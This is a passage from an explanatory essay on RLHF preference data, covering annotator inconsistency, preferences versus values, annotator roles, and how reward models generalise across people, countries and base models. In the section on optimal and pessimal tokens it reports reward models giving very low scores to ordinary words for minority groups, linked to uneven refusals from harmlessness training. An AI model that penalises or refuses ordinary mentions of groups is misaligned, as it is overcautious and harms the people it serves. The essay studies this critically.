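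Removing half the annotators at random would also have flipped some verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how many. PluriHarms is especially prone to such flips because Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases and aimed to draw 64% of their prompts from the middle three of 11 levels of harm. Filtering annotators would presumably change fewer verdicts in a dataset of clearer cases.

A more serious problem is how the researchers decided who was inconsistent. PluriHarms annotators rated each prompt only once, so nobody could check whether they would repeat their answers. Instead, the researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator:

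inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / expected variance in random groups of the same annotator's ratings

An annotator who rates every privacy prompt about 60 gets a low ratio for privacy. An annotator who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a serious invasion of privacy 90 gets a high ratio, even if they would give the same answers tomorrow. PluriHarms includes prompts ranging from benign to harmful by design, so a high ratio could reflect careful distinctions between prompts rather than inconsistency.

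This affects the paper's most important claim, that unstable judgements tend to be too permissive. Annotators with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65. But perhaps people who treat a whole topic as off limits get low ratios and also rate more prompts as harmful. The correlation therefore doesn't establish the paper's claim.

Li and colleagues interpret disagreement in the same data as a sign of real differences between people. Annotators with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, while those who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. These traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, while the content of the prompts explained 27%, but random noise would not correlate with people's backgrounds at all. The two papers are compatible, since a person can have a real standard of harm and still apply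 it inconsistently.

### Does the noise average out?

A large dataset can average out individual annotators' errors when those errors are independent and not biased in one direction. If each annotator's rating is typically off by 20 points, the average of five ratings is typically off by about 9 (20/√5), and the average of 100 ratings by 2.

The same applies to choices between two texts. Suppose half of the annotators have no preference between replies A and B, and 60% of the others prefer A. If those without a preference guess evenly, A receives

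0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 50% = 55%

of the votes. The guesses make the lead look smaller, but the right reply still wins. Now suppose B is longer, and annotators without a preference pick the longer reply 70% of the time. A receives

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%

and loses. Hiring more annotators would only measure the 45% more precisely.

So the reply fails if the errors tend to go in the same direction. The inconsistency ratio is weak evidence that they do, but two other results are better evidence. The second wording of the reactor prompt lowered the average rating by 15 points. Anthropic's annotators often preferred replies with broken web links, and additional annotators who didn't click the links would have made the same mistake. Averaging does not remove these errors, but nobody has measured how large they are across a whole preference dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering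 annotators would produce a better reward model.

A more elaborate statistical model that gives each annotator their own error rate would help with a few careless people, but comparing annotators with each other won't reveal a mistake that nearly all of them make. Ghafouri and colleagues add that the remedy depends on the failure. Researchers should discard an answer with no preference behind it, but rewrite the question if annotators misunderstood it.

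### Do the findings extend to simple helpfulness tasks?

Ghafouri and colleagues say that many RLHF tasks probably record stable preferences, especially those where one reply is clearly better than the other. Their own tests differed from such tasks. PluriHarms annotators rated prompts rather than replies, and both datasets used a scale of about 100 points. Someone whose idea of a "60" changes from day to day may still reliably pick the better of two replies shown side by side.

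Of the 44 cases that researchers selected from PRISM because the scores conflicted, eight concerned factual questions rather than difficult moral ones. In one, an annotator gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game). These cases show that ordinary questions can produce erratic scores, but because they were selected for conflicting scores, they don't show how often this happens.

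For simple tasks, whether a choice reveals a preference probably depends largely on how close the two texts are. When one summary is accurate and the other is garbled, there is little reason to doubt that annotators prefer the accurate one. But many choices between summaries from the same well-trained model may be little better than guesses, as the 60% agreement rate for summaries from OpenAI's larger RLHF model suggests.

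The direct test is to ask the same people the same questions again. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used preference datasets rarely include repeated questions. They estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### "Helpful, honest and harmless"

Even a perfectly consistent annotator has to decide what the question means. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic proposed "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria for an aligned AI, partly because the words were simple and memorable. They acknowledged that the criteria were "at least somewhat subjective" and that whoever deployed an AI would have to take responsibility for how they defined alignment. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) argues that later work adopted the three words but neglected this caution.

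The HH-RLHF audit found that the less harmful of two replies may still be harmful. Annotators also judge one conversation at a time, but Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that many harms depend on how people and institutions use a system. For example, one misleading product review does little damage, but a million could make reviews useless.

Honesty is even harder to judge from a comparison. If annotators don't check whether a reply is accurate, their choice measures how convincing it sounds. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and Aji in which answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

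Helpfulness can mean doing what the user asked or questioning whether the request was wise. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) notes that other researchers have broken it down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and concludes that none of the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" names a single quality.

People can often agree that a reply is helpful without agreeing on a definition, so their judgements can be useful even though the word is vague. The vagueness matters when, for example, one reply is more accurate and the other is easier to follow. The annotator has to weigh accuracy against clarity, and the label doesn't record how. If a chatbot's "helpfulness" score later rises, we can't tell from the score alone whether its replies have become more accurate or only clearer.

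### What a preference leaves out

A dataset that does record what annotators preferred may still not show what they value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are an inadequate representation of values.

They begin by noting that a preference places one option above another without giving a reason. "Preference" can also mean a tendency to choose an option, a liking for it, or a considered judgement that it is better. A person on a diet may reach for the cake and enjoy it more than fruit, yet judge that the fruit is the better choice. That person prefers the cake in the first two senses and the fruit in the third.

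Values such as honesty, health or beauty have more content than preferences. Calling a reply honest both describes and praises it, and anyone who understands the word can apply it to new cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people form their preferences from values and other reasons, so a record of the preferences alone leaves out what is needed to extend them to new cases. For example, two annotators might both choose a chatbot reply that declines to diagnose a rash, one because they think chatbots should be cautious about medicine and the other because they found the rival reply badly written. Their labels would be identical in the dataset, but they might well disagree if the rival reply were a well-written diagnosis.

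Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people cannot settle some choices by weighing everything on one scale. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. If the options were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year in one country would settle the choice, and it plainly wouldn't. A reward model cannot represent this because it gives each option a number, so one option must score higher or the two must be equal.

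This objection is weaker for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can be appropriate when people readily trade one consideration against another, as they do when buying groceries or planning a trip. Choosing between two short summaries seems to be such a task, but deciding how a general-purpose chatbot should treat a user in distress is not.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that annotators usually report their own preferences. A judge at a dog show can pick the best poodle without wanting a poodle. Similarly, an annotator asked which summary is better judges how good each one is as a summary, and may not want to read either. What people would enjoy can also differ from what they think is right. They imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted short stories. In their example, most say yes, but this doesn't show that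 those users think developers should build one, all things considered.

### Values that depend on the situation

In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how a person's social position affects what they know, to argue that values themselves take shape in particular situations. People can differ over what a value means. For example, one person may think fairness requires doing the most for the worst off, and another that it requires treating like cases alike. The way to honour a value also varies with the setting. A lender that cares about fairness may worry most about approving loans that people can't repay, while a hospital may worry most about missed diagnoses. People also rank values differently, such as free speech and protection from hate speech.

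They illustrate the danger for RLHF with an imagined annotator who asks a chatbot for advice about stress. One reply offers practical strategies and the other offers sympathy. The annotator is under severe stress and picks sympathy. Because the dataset doesn't record the stress, the developers end up with a chatbot that generally favours sympathy over practical advice.

The example exaggerates the effect of one choice, since a reward model also learns from thousands of other comparisons, including some where people wanted advice. The model can also take the stress into account if the user's message describes it. But when the text leaves out a relevant detail, the model can learn at most what people wanted on average. Arzberger and colleagues argue from theory and an invented case, and do not measure how often this happens. They also expect people in similar circumstances to have a good deal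 in common.

Unstable preferences do not prove that someone's values are unstable, although they make those values harder to infer. In the stress example, someone who wants sympathy on Monday and advice on Friday may value the same thing on both days, such as being able to cope. An annotator who scored the neutral answer about Kanye West 87 and then 54 may likewise have cared about both fairness and frankness all along.

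### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are critics of preference data, but they also give its best defence. They argue that RLHF already works, in effect, by teaching models the standards for a role, such as what makes a good assistant. Annotators apply a standard when they choose, and their choices "serve as data" from which a model can learn an approximation of it. Preferences can therefore be useful without being values, because the model is meant to learn the standard behind them.

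RLHF can sensibly be understood as using annotators' choices as evidence of their values, much as a doctor uses a temperature reading as evidence of an infection. Choices can also show more than a ranking if researchers design the comparisons well. If annotators repeatedly choose an unwelcome truth over a pleasant falsehood, and the replies are otherwise alike, that is good evidence that they put honesty before comfort in such cases. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly compared whatever replies their models produced, which differ in many respects at once, instead of constructing comparisons like this.

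The defence also gives up the broader claim, since it supports saying only that a model has learned a standard of good assistance as its annotators understood it. The annotators' choices can't show whether that standard is good or who was entitled to set it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected should negotiate and agree on such standards, but they describe their paper as a critical review and do not claim to have a decisive argument for any one thesis.

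### Three roles for annotators

An annotator's choice is evidence of different things depending on the annotator's role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the first, extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the second, evidence, they help the designers learn either a fact about the output or what a community thinks of it. In the third, authority, they have a right to decide, because they represent the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a "mini-legislature".

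Coyne uses the roles to judge how developers choose, instruct and check annotators. They also determine what a developer can claim afterwards:

| Role | Suitable annotators | Is disagreement among annotators a problem? | Claim the choices could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who reproduce the designers' judgements | Yes | The model follows its designers' standard |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | The model's replies are more accurate, or safer |
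| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | No, it is part of the finding | The model reflects that community's views |
| Authority | A random or representative group | No, it is to be expected | The public had a legitimate say in how the model behaves |

None of these is a claim that a model is aligned with human values. Even the last is about who made the decision, and a legitimate decision can be a compromise that matches nobody's values exactly. Coyne also finds that some papers, including the one that introduced DPO, fit any of the roles because they take preference data for granted.

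Coyne classes the TL;DR project as extension, which fits how OpenAI selected and corrected its annotators. For annotators in this role, agreement with researchers is the right thing to check, and the 77% agreement rate supports the claim that the reward model learned OpenAI's standard for short summaries. The phrase "human preferences" instead implies that the annotators' choices are evidence of what people like, but OpenAI's selection made the annotators unsuitable for providing that evidence.

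Coyne allows extension and evidence to overlap in one case, when the designers want annotators to track something beyond the designers' own opinions. OpenAI's researchers wanted accurate summaries, so an annotator who noticed an error that a researcher had missed would have served them better by disagreeing. The annotators' choices can therefore be evidence of how accurate the summaries are.

HH-RLHF is harder to classify. Coyne counts it as evidence because Bai and colleagues let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves and did not select them for agreement, but it is unclear what the dataset is evidence of. If harmfulness is a matter of fact, the annotators needed relevant knowledge, but Anthropic chose its select group mainly for the quality of their conversations. The 63% agreement between annotators and researchers would then be a warning sign. If harmfulness is a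 matter of what the public thinks, that figure is no cause for concern, but the annotators needed to be a representative sample, and they weren't.

The helpfulness half of the data can more plausibly be treated as evidence, but only of whether a reply gave annotators what they had asked for, not of whether it was true. Anthropic's detailed instructions also bring this half closer to extension, in which annotators apply the designers' standard. Coyne thinks mixing the two roles is usually inconsistent, because an annotator can't both follow that standard and judge independently of it.

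Annotators may not know which role they have. Someone asked to pick the more harmful reply could apply their own view, guess the company's policy or imagine what most people would say. Coyne suggests this confusion may partly explain why annotators often disagree. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues add that paid annotators have an incentive to give the answers they think their employer wants. So even without detailed instructions, some of Anthropic's harmlessness labels may record what annotators guessed Anthropic wanted.

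Neither project gave annotators authority, since both companies kept the final say. Bai and colleagues come closer to the third role when they suggest that an independent organisation could give more of society a say. That role would require the organisation to choose people who represent the public, and developers to agree in advance to accept decisions they disliked.

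## How far do the learned scores carry beyond the people and tasks behind them?

Developers collect comparisons to predict choices nobody has recorded. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of pairs may then score millions of replies for users who have never labelled anything. How well its scores predict people's choices depends on what differs from the training data. Sometimes the same people judge replies to new prompts. Sometimes the annotators are new but come from the same pool, such as other American freelancers on Upwork. Sometimes the chatbot serves a different population, such as people in Mexico.

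Ordinary test accuracy measures only how well a reward model predicts the same people's choices on new prompts for the same kind of task. Researchers usually set aside a random share of the comparisons before training and afterwards count how many of these the model gets right, so the same annotators made both the training and the test choices. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) calls this intra-user generalisation. It uses inter-user generalisation to mean predicting the choices of people outside the training data, which researchers test by setting aside people instead of comparisons. OpenAI did this with some annotators for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model. Such a test requires a record of who made each choice, and testing a new population requires collecting choices from its members.

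### What 68,800 comparisons from 20 people are worth

Suppose 20 annotators supply 68,800 comparisons, 3,440 each, and a researcher uses them to estimate how often people prefer the longer of two replies. (The numbers are loosely modelled on an early stage of HH-RLHF.) An annotator who likes detail will keep picking the longer reply, so another choice from that person adds less information than a choice from somebody new. Survey statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

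effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of comparisons, m is the number per annotator, and ρ is the correlation between choices by the same person. Take ρ to be 0.05. This is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for this question. If people pick the longer reply half the time on average, it means that individual rates typically lie about 11 percentage points above or below 50%. Then

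68,800 / (1 + 3,439 × 0.05) ≈ 398

and the 68,800 comparisons are worth about 400 independent answers. The estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points, whereas 68,800 separate people would give one of 0.4 points.

Asking the same 20 people for twice as many comparisons would raise the effective sample from 398 to 399. Spreading the original 68,800 comparisons over 1,000 people would raise it to about 15,700. The effective sample also depends heavily on the assumed correlation. With the original 20 people and 68,800 comparisons, it is about 1,900 if the correlation is 0.01 and about 100 if it is 0.2.

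This calculation applies only to claims about people at large. A researcher can estimate the 20 annotators' own preferences very precisely, because each of them made 3,440 choices. The formula also assumes that the 20 are a random sample of the wider population. People who take labelling jobs on a freelancing site are not a random sample, and hiring more of them would not correct the bias.

Barreto and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for reward models by deriving an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. Adding annotators lowers this limit towards zero, while collecting more comparisons from each annotator lowers it only to a fixed level above zero. For a fixed budget, the limit is lowest when each comparison comes from a different person. The actual gap may be smaller than the limit, and a small group may represent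 the population well if people mostly agree.

### New prompts

Reward models usually do well on new prompts similar to those in their training data. They can also work, though less well, on moderately different material, as OpenAI's model for Reddit summaries did on news.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use causal inference to work out when predictions about new people and tasks are safe. One condition is that whatever shapes people's judgements must not also determine which texts they judge. Their example is a dataset in which medical experts ask specialised questions and prefer answers full of jargon. A model trained on it could wrongly predict that a layperson who asks the same question wants jargon too. HH-RLHF is open to this problem because Anthropic's annotators wrote their own prompts.

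The other important condition is overlap, which means that the features affecting people's choices must appear in enough different combinations. If every truthful reply in a dataset also follows the user's instructions, we can't tell which of the two qualities people were rewarding, however large the dataset is.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, whose replies come with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated artificial choices by a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. Then they trained reward models on subsets in which the two qualities were more or less strongly correlated:

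| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on new pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The four reward models have almost the same ordinary test accuracy (middle column), but the last one does much worse when truthful replies tend to ignore instructions. A developer who looked only at test accuracy would miss this. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following is 0.63.

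HH-RLHF is an extreme case, because annotators judged helpfulness on one set of prompts and harmfulness on another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what reward models can learn from data split this way. They used a version of the dataset to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, so that every pair was labeled for both qualities, and they told the models which quality to judge. Models trained on data that kept Anthropic's split did well on new pairs that followed it. But their accuracy fell to just under 55% when they had to judge the helpfulness of replies to red-teaming prompts, or the harmlessness of replies to ordinary requests.

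As the researchers increased the overlap by adding more pairs of the missing kind to the training data, all the models improved on those pairs. Models trained to ignore the type of prompt did even better, except when the training data had no overlap. The labels were synthetic, so the percentages are weak evidence about real annotators. But the experiment shows that the failure came from how the data was collected, and that collecting it differently would largely avoid the problem.

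### New people

PRISM, discussed earlier for its inconsistent scores, is also the best-known attempt to record who holds which preferences. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023 (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Two groups of about 300 each roughly matched the UK and US populations by age, gender and ethnicity, and the rest came from 33 smaller national studies.

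Participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held six conversations: two on any topic, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike OpenAI's annotators, they received no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

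Kirk and colleagues found that model rankings depend on who is asked. They ranked 21 models by participants' ratings, then recalculated the ranking for different groups. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Rankings also depended on the subject. Zephyr, an open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of the regional differences are probably due to chance, since random samples of 100 participants were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly.

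In another experiment, a sample of participants chose one model for everybody. Small samples were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly. When only American men chose, other Americans tended to be worse off. A sample of 100 white Americans appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than a representative sample of the same size, but non-white participants were worse off, which an average rating would hide. Even the most popular model in the US sample was participants' favourite only 45% of the time when it was among the four on offer.

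PRISM also contains evidence that preferences are widely shared. Survey participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little variation. Their ratings of the importance of a chatbot reflecting their values averaged 54 and varied widely. People from different backgrounds also raised the same subjects. When Kirk and colleagues grouped similar opening messages, 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would predict. A reward model would probably carry over better on accuracy and clarity than on moral questions, where people who had asked the same thing, such as "Does God exist?", still preferred different replies.

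Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used PRISM to test reward models directly. They took an existing OpenAssistant reward model and measured how often it predicted the preferences of participants in seven countries. They then trained a copy for each country on its participants' ratings, setting aside 15% of the participants for the test. The first column of results therefore shows transfer to a new population, and the second shows transfer to new people from a population the model has seen:

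| Country | Existing reward model | After training on that country's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% |

The existing model did better than chance in every country, though only barely in Mexico. Local training raised accuracy by 3.6 points on average but lowered it in South Africa. Some of the gain may come from learning about PRISM's unusual conversations rather than about the country. PRISM has only about 900 participants outside its UK and US samples, so the test groups were small. A few unusual people could shift a country's figure.

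Another of the team's results suggests that the countries share many preferences. The team trained models only on the comparisons in which a country's participants had disagreed with the existing reward model, expecting these to capture what was distinctive about the country. The models averaged 46.9% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. Training only on disagreements had left out the preferences that participants shared with everyone else, and some of the disagreements were presumably slips or guesses.

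### Preferences that the replies don't test

Recruiting more varied annotators helps little if the replies they compare are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but can only choose between an apple and a banana. The choice shows which of those two the person prefers, but not that they wanted a mamey.

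Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, each with four replies. The researchers had written or edited three of these so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts that political scientists use to compare countries: traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression. In all five countries, people's choices varied widely, but the average was close to balanced. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular, self-expressive side and matched only 41% of the human scores.

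The survey probably overstates how much people differ, because each participant's position on one contrast is based on about seven choices, and a person choosing at random could easily land far from the middle. But chance can't explain why the models lean so consistently in one direction, or why their replies offer so little choice. On average, only 15% of one model's sets of four replies included a traditional reply, and 30% included one that favoured security.

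This problem was fairly easy to reduce. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", those figures rose to 60% and 53%. Common training methods struggled to learn all four kinds of values from the original PRISM replies, even though 21 different models had written them, but every method did better with the deliberately varied replies. The researchers then used this way of generating replies to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

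### Scores for words that nobody compared

A reward model will score any text, including text unlike anything its annotators saw. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used this to examine ten leading open reward models. They recorded each model's score for every token in its vocabulary as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

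Two models from the same developer produced very different rankings. One ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the other ranked "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence in the first model, and mostly fragments of computer code in the second.

Both models gave very low scores to some ordinary words for groups of people, such as "blacks" in one and "homosexuals" in the other. A separate search for the lowest-scoring short answers found "Jews" in answers to questions about both the greatest and the worst thing ever. The model therefore seems to penalise any mention of the group. If it simply rated the group as bad, the word should score well as an answer to the second question. Christian and colleagues suspect harmlessness training is responsible, because words for minorities appear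 so often in rejected replies. That would fit the uneven refusals in the HH-RLHF audit, but developers had documented their training data too poorly for the researchers to check this explanation.

For an outside comparison, the researchers used data from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. The data covered 12,515 users, 1.8 million choices and more than 7,300 items. The researchers used the reward models to rank items by which "single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever" and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users. Ignoring ties, this means the order of a pair matched about 78% of the time between two reward models and about 65% of the time between a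 reward model and the users.

The scores carried over to some extent, even to a different group of people answering an unusual question about things no annotator had been asked to rank. All ten models' rankings agreed with the users' more than chance would predict, and five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. But one ranked "Sports bra" first, and the users' top item, "Universe", came about 320th on average among the models. "Black people" came about 203rd for the users and 6,591st for the models.

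Part of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. Users who rank gravity 7th and breathing about 16th seem to be judging importance, which isn't quite the same as greatness. They are also self-selected visitors, not a representative sample of humanity. The overall figure of 0.29 is therefore weak evidence that reward models misjudge what people value. The fall of more than 6,000 places for "Black people" would be hard to explain in the same way.

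### What comes from the base model

One developer trained both the "love" and "freedom" models on the same preference data, so the annotators can't have caused the difference. The "love" model started from Gemma and the "freedom" model from Llama, two base models that had already learned from an enormous amount of text.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models using two word lists from psychology. One list covers agency, meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "freedom"), and the other covers communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family"). Across 54 versions of a question, reward models built on Llama favoured agency words and those built on Gemma favoured communion words. The base models differed in the same way in how likely they were to produce these words before any preference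 training.

They next trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. The two models differed most at the start of training. The gap narrowed as the Llama model came to score words such as "families" higher and the Gemma model came to score words such as "choice" higher. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed, but it largely disappeared when the models were trained on about 100,000 or more comparisons from another source.

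This is encouraging for preference data, because comparisons of ordinary chatbot replies changed how the models answered a one-word question about what matters most, and made two different models more alike. But reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. A Llama and Gemma pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still differed from each other, though the training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities. The study covered only two groups of values, and the amount of data needed could be quite different for others.

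These results make it harder to attribute a reward model's values to its annotators. The comparisons probably determine most of the score when they bear directly on a question, such as which of two summaries is better, but the base model's biases can remain on questions the comparisons barely cover. Before claiming that annotators taught a reward model to score freedom above love, a developer should at least train a second reward model on a different base model and check whether it does the same.

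### Telling a reward model what someone values

If one set of scores doesn't suit everyone, a developer could describe the user to the reward model and ask it for scores that suit that user. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works. It created 288 artificial users by combining 18 sets of real answers to the World Values Survey with 16 combinations of preferences about style, such as warm or cold and long or short. GPT-4o wrote pairs of replies to questions from PRISM, and six models had to pick the reply that suited the user. Four were general language models acting as judges and two were trained reward models.

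With no information about the user, the model that eventually did best was right 42% of the time. With a full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style, it reached just under 75%. Given only the statements relevant to the question, the best models scored over 99%, partly because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions. Even so, the models could clearly act on a stated value when somebody had picked it out for them, but they had trouble finding it among 200 others. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be better at this.

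When one reply suited the user's values and the other suited the user's preferred style, all six models usually chose the one that suited the style, unless the instructions specified which to prioritize. A religious user who likes short answers could therefore get short answers that ignore religion. Without a user profile, the models tended to prefer secular replies and liberal positions on moral questions.

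*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about whose views reward models match most closely. The study had seven reward models score the possible answers to US opinion survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 social groups. The closest matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education. The ranking of groups was fairly similar across models.

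Ghate and colleagues recorded which of two replies a model preferred, while Elle compared whole distributions of answers. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, the percentages converted from those scores will be nearly even. They will then look most like a group whose members are divided, whichever answer the model scores highest. That could explain the result, but the study doesn't show whether it does. Elle also tried describing a group in the prompt and found no evidence that this steered the reward models away from their biases. Those models were mostly older and smaller than the judges in EVALUESTEER, which may be why the descriptions helped so much less.

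Another approach is to learn about a new user from a few of their choices instead of a description. Barreto and colleagues designed a reward model that first learns, from many annotators, a set of features on which people's preferences vary. For a new user, it learns only how much weight that person gives each feature. They tested it on 500 artificial users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten examples in a prompt, did no better than chance.

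Real people's tastes are unlikely to be so simple or so consistently applied. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models, most of them trained on real people's choices, as stand-ins for users. With 50 comparisons from each stand-in, their model usually matched or beat a reward model that treats everyone alike. A developer using this method would still need varied annotators to discover the features, but would no longer have to assume that a new user wants what the average annotator wanted.

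## What would a calibrated claim say?

A calibrated claim is as strong as its evidence allows. (A reward model is calibrated in a different sense, when its probabilities match how often annotators make each choice.) *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, comes close to making such a claim. It says the training aligns GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the annotators and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

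### "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues describe whose preferences shaped their model, starting with the annotators, about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. The researchers gave candidates a screening test and looked for people who agreed with them about 75% of the time on which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better. Of the 19 annotators who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

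The researchers also name themselves as an influence, because they wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions in a chat room. OpenAI's customers were another influence. They supplied about 80% of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training data through the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, and annotators wrote the rest. For most of the project, customers joined from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues say that these customers do not represent everyone who uses language models, let alone everyone the models affect. A customer may also want something its own users don't, such as a chatbot that keeps them on a platform for as long as possible.

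The researchers tested in two ways whether the results held for other annotators. First, they hired a separate group from the same vendors, without the screening test, and used none of that group's choices for training. These annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. Second, they divided the original annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by annotators in the group left out.

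These results support a claim about contractors whom OpenAI might hire in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues claim no more than that. They say that broader groups of users need more study and that they do not claim to have found the right people to ask.

### Where the precision slipped

The abstract is less exact. It describes "an avenue for aligning language models with user intent" and calls human feedback "a promising direction for aligning language models with human intent". These phrases present alignment with intent as an aim, but the users who wrote the prompts never judged whether InstructGPT had done what they intended. Annotators inferred the intention from strangers' prompts, and the researchers warn in the main text that the annotators could have inferred wrongly. The abstract also reports that InstructGPT's outputs "are preferred" in "human evaluations", without mentioning that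 OpenAI had hired and instructed the evaluators.

One sentence in the paper's discussion goes further, describing RLHF as "very effective at making language models more helpful to users". It presents a result about users, but the judgments in the study came from annotators.

The public announcement, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), is uneven in the same way. It opens by calling the models "much better at following user intentions than GPT‑3" and closes by reporting progress on aligning general-purpose AI systems "with human intentions". The section in between is as careful as anything in the paper. OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to the preferences of its annotators and researchers and those implicit in its rules for customers, and says that none of this guarantees alignment with "any broader group".

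Neither document claims that InstructGPT learned human values. The overgeneralization from annotators to users, and then to humans in general, occurs mainly in the summaries.

### What the claim has to state

Each preference comparison records what one person did in one situation. Call the annotator a, the instructions i, the prompt x and the two outputs y₁ and y₂. The dataset is evidence about

P(a chooses y₁ over y₂, given i and x)

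A reward model usually isn't given the annotators' identities or instructions, so researchers have to describe them. In a calibrated claim, they state who chose, under what instructions, between which outputs and on what tasks. They also give an agreement rate, because choices that annotators rarely agree on are weaker evidence of a shared preference, and they name the other people and prompts on which they have tested the model's scores.

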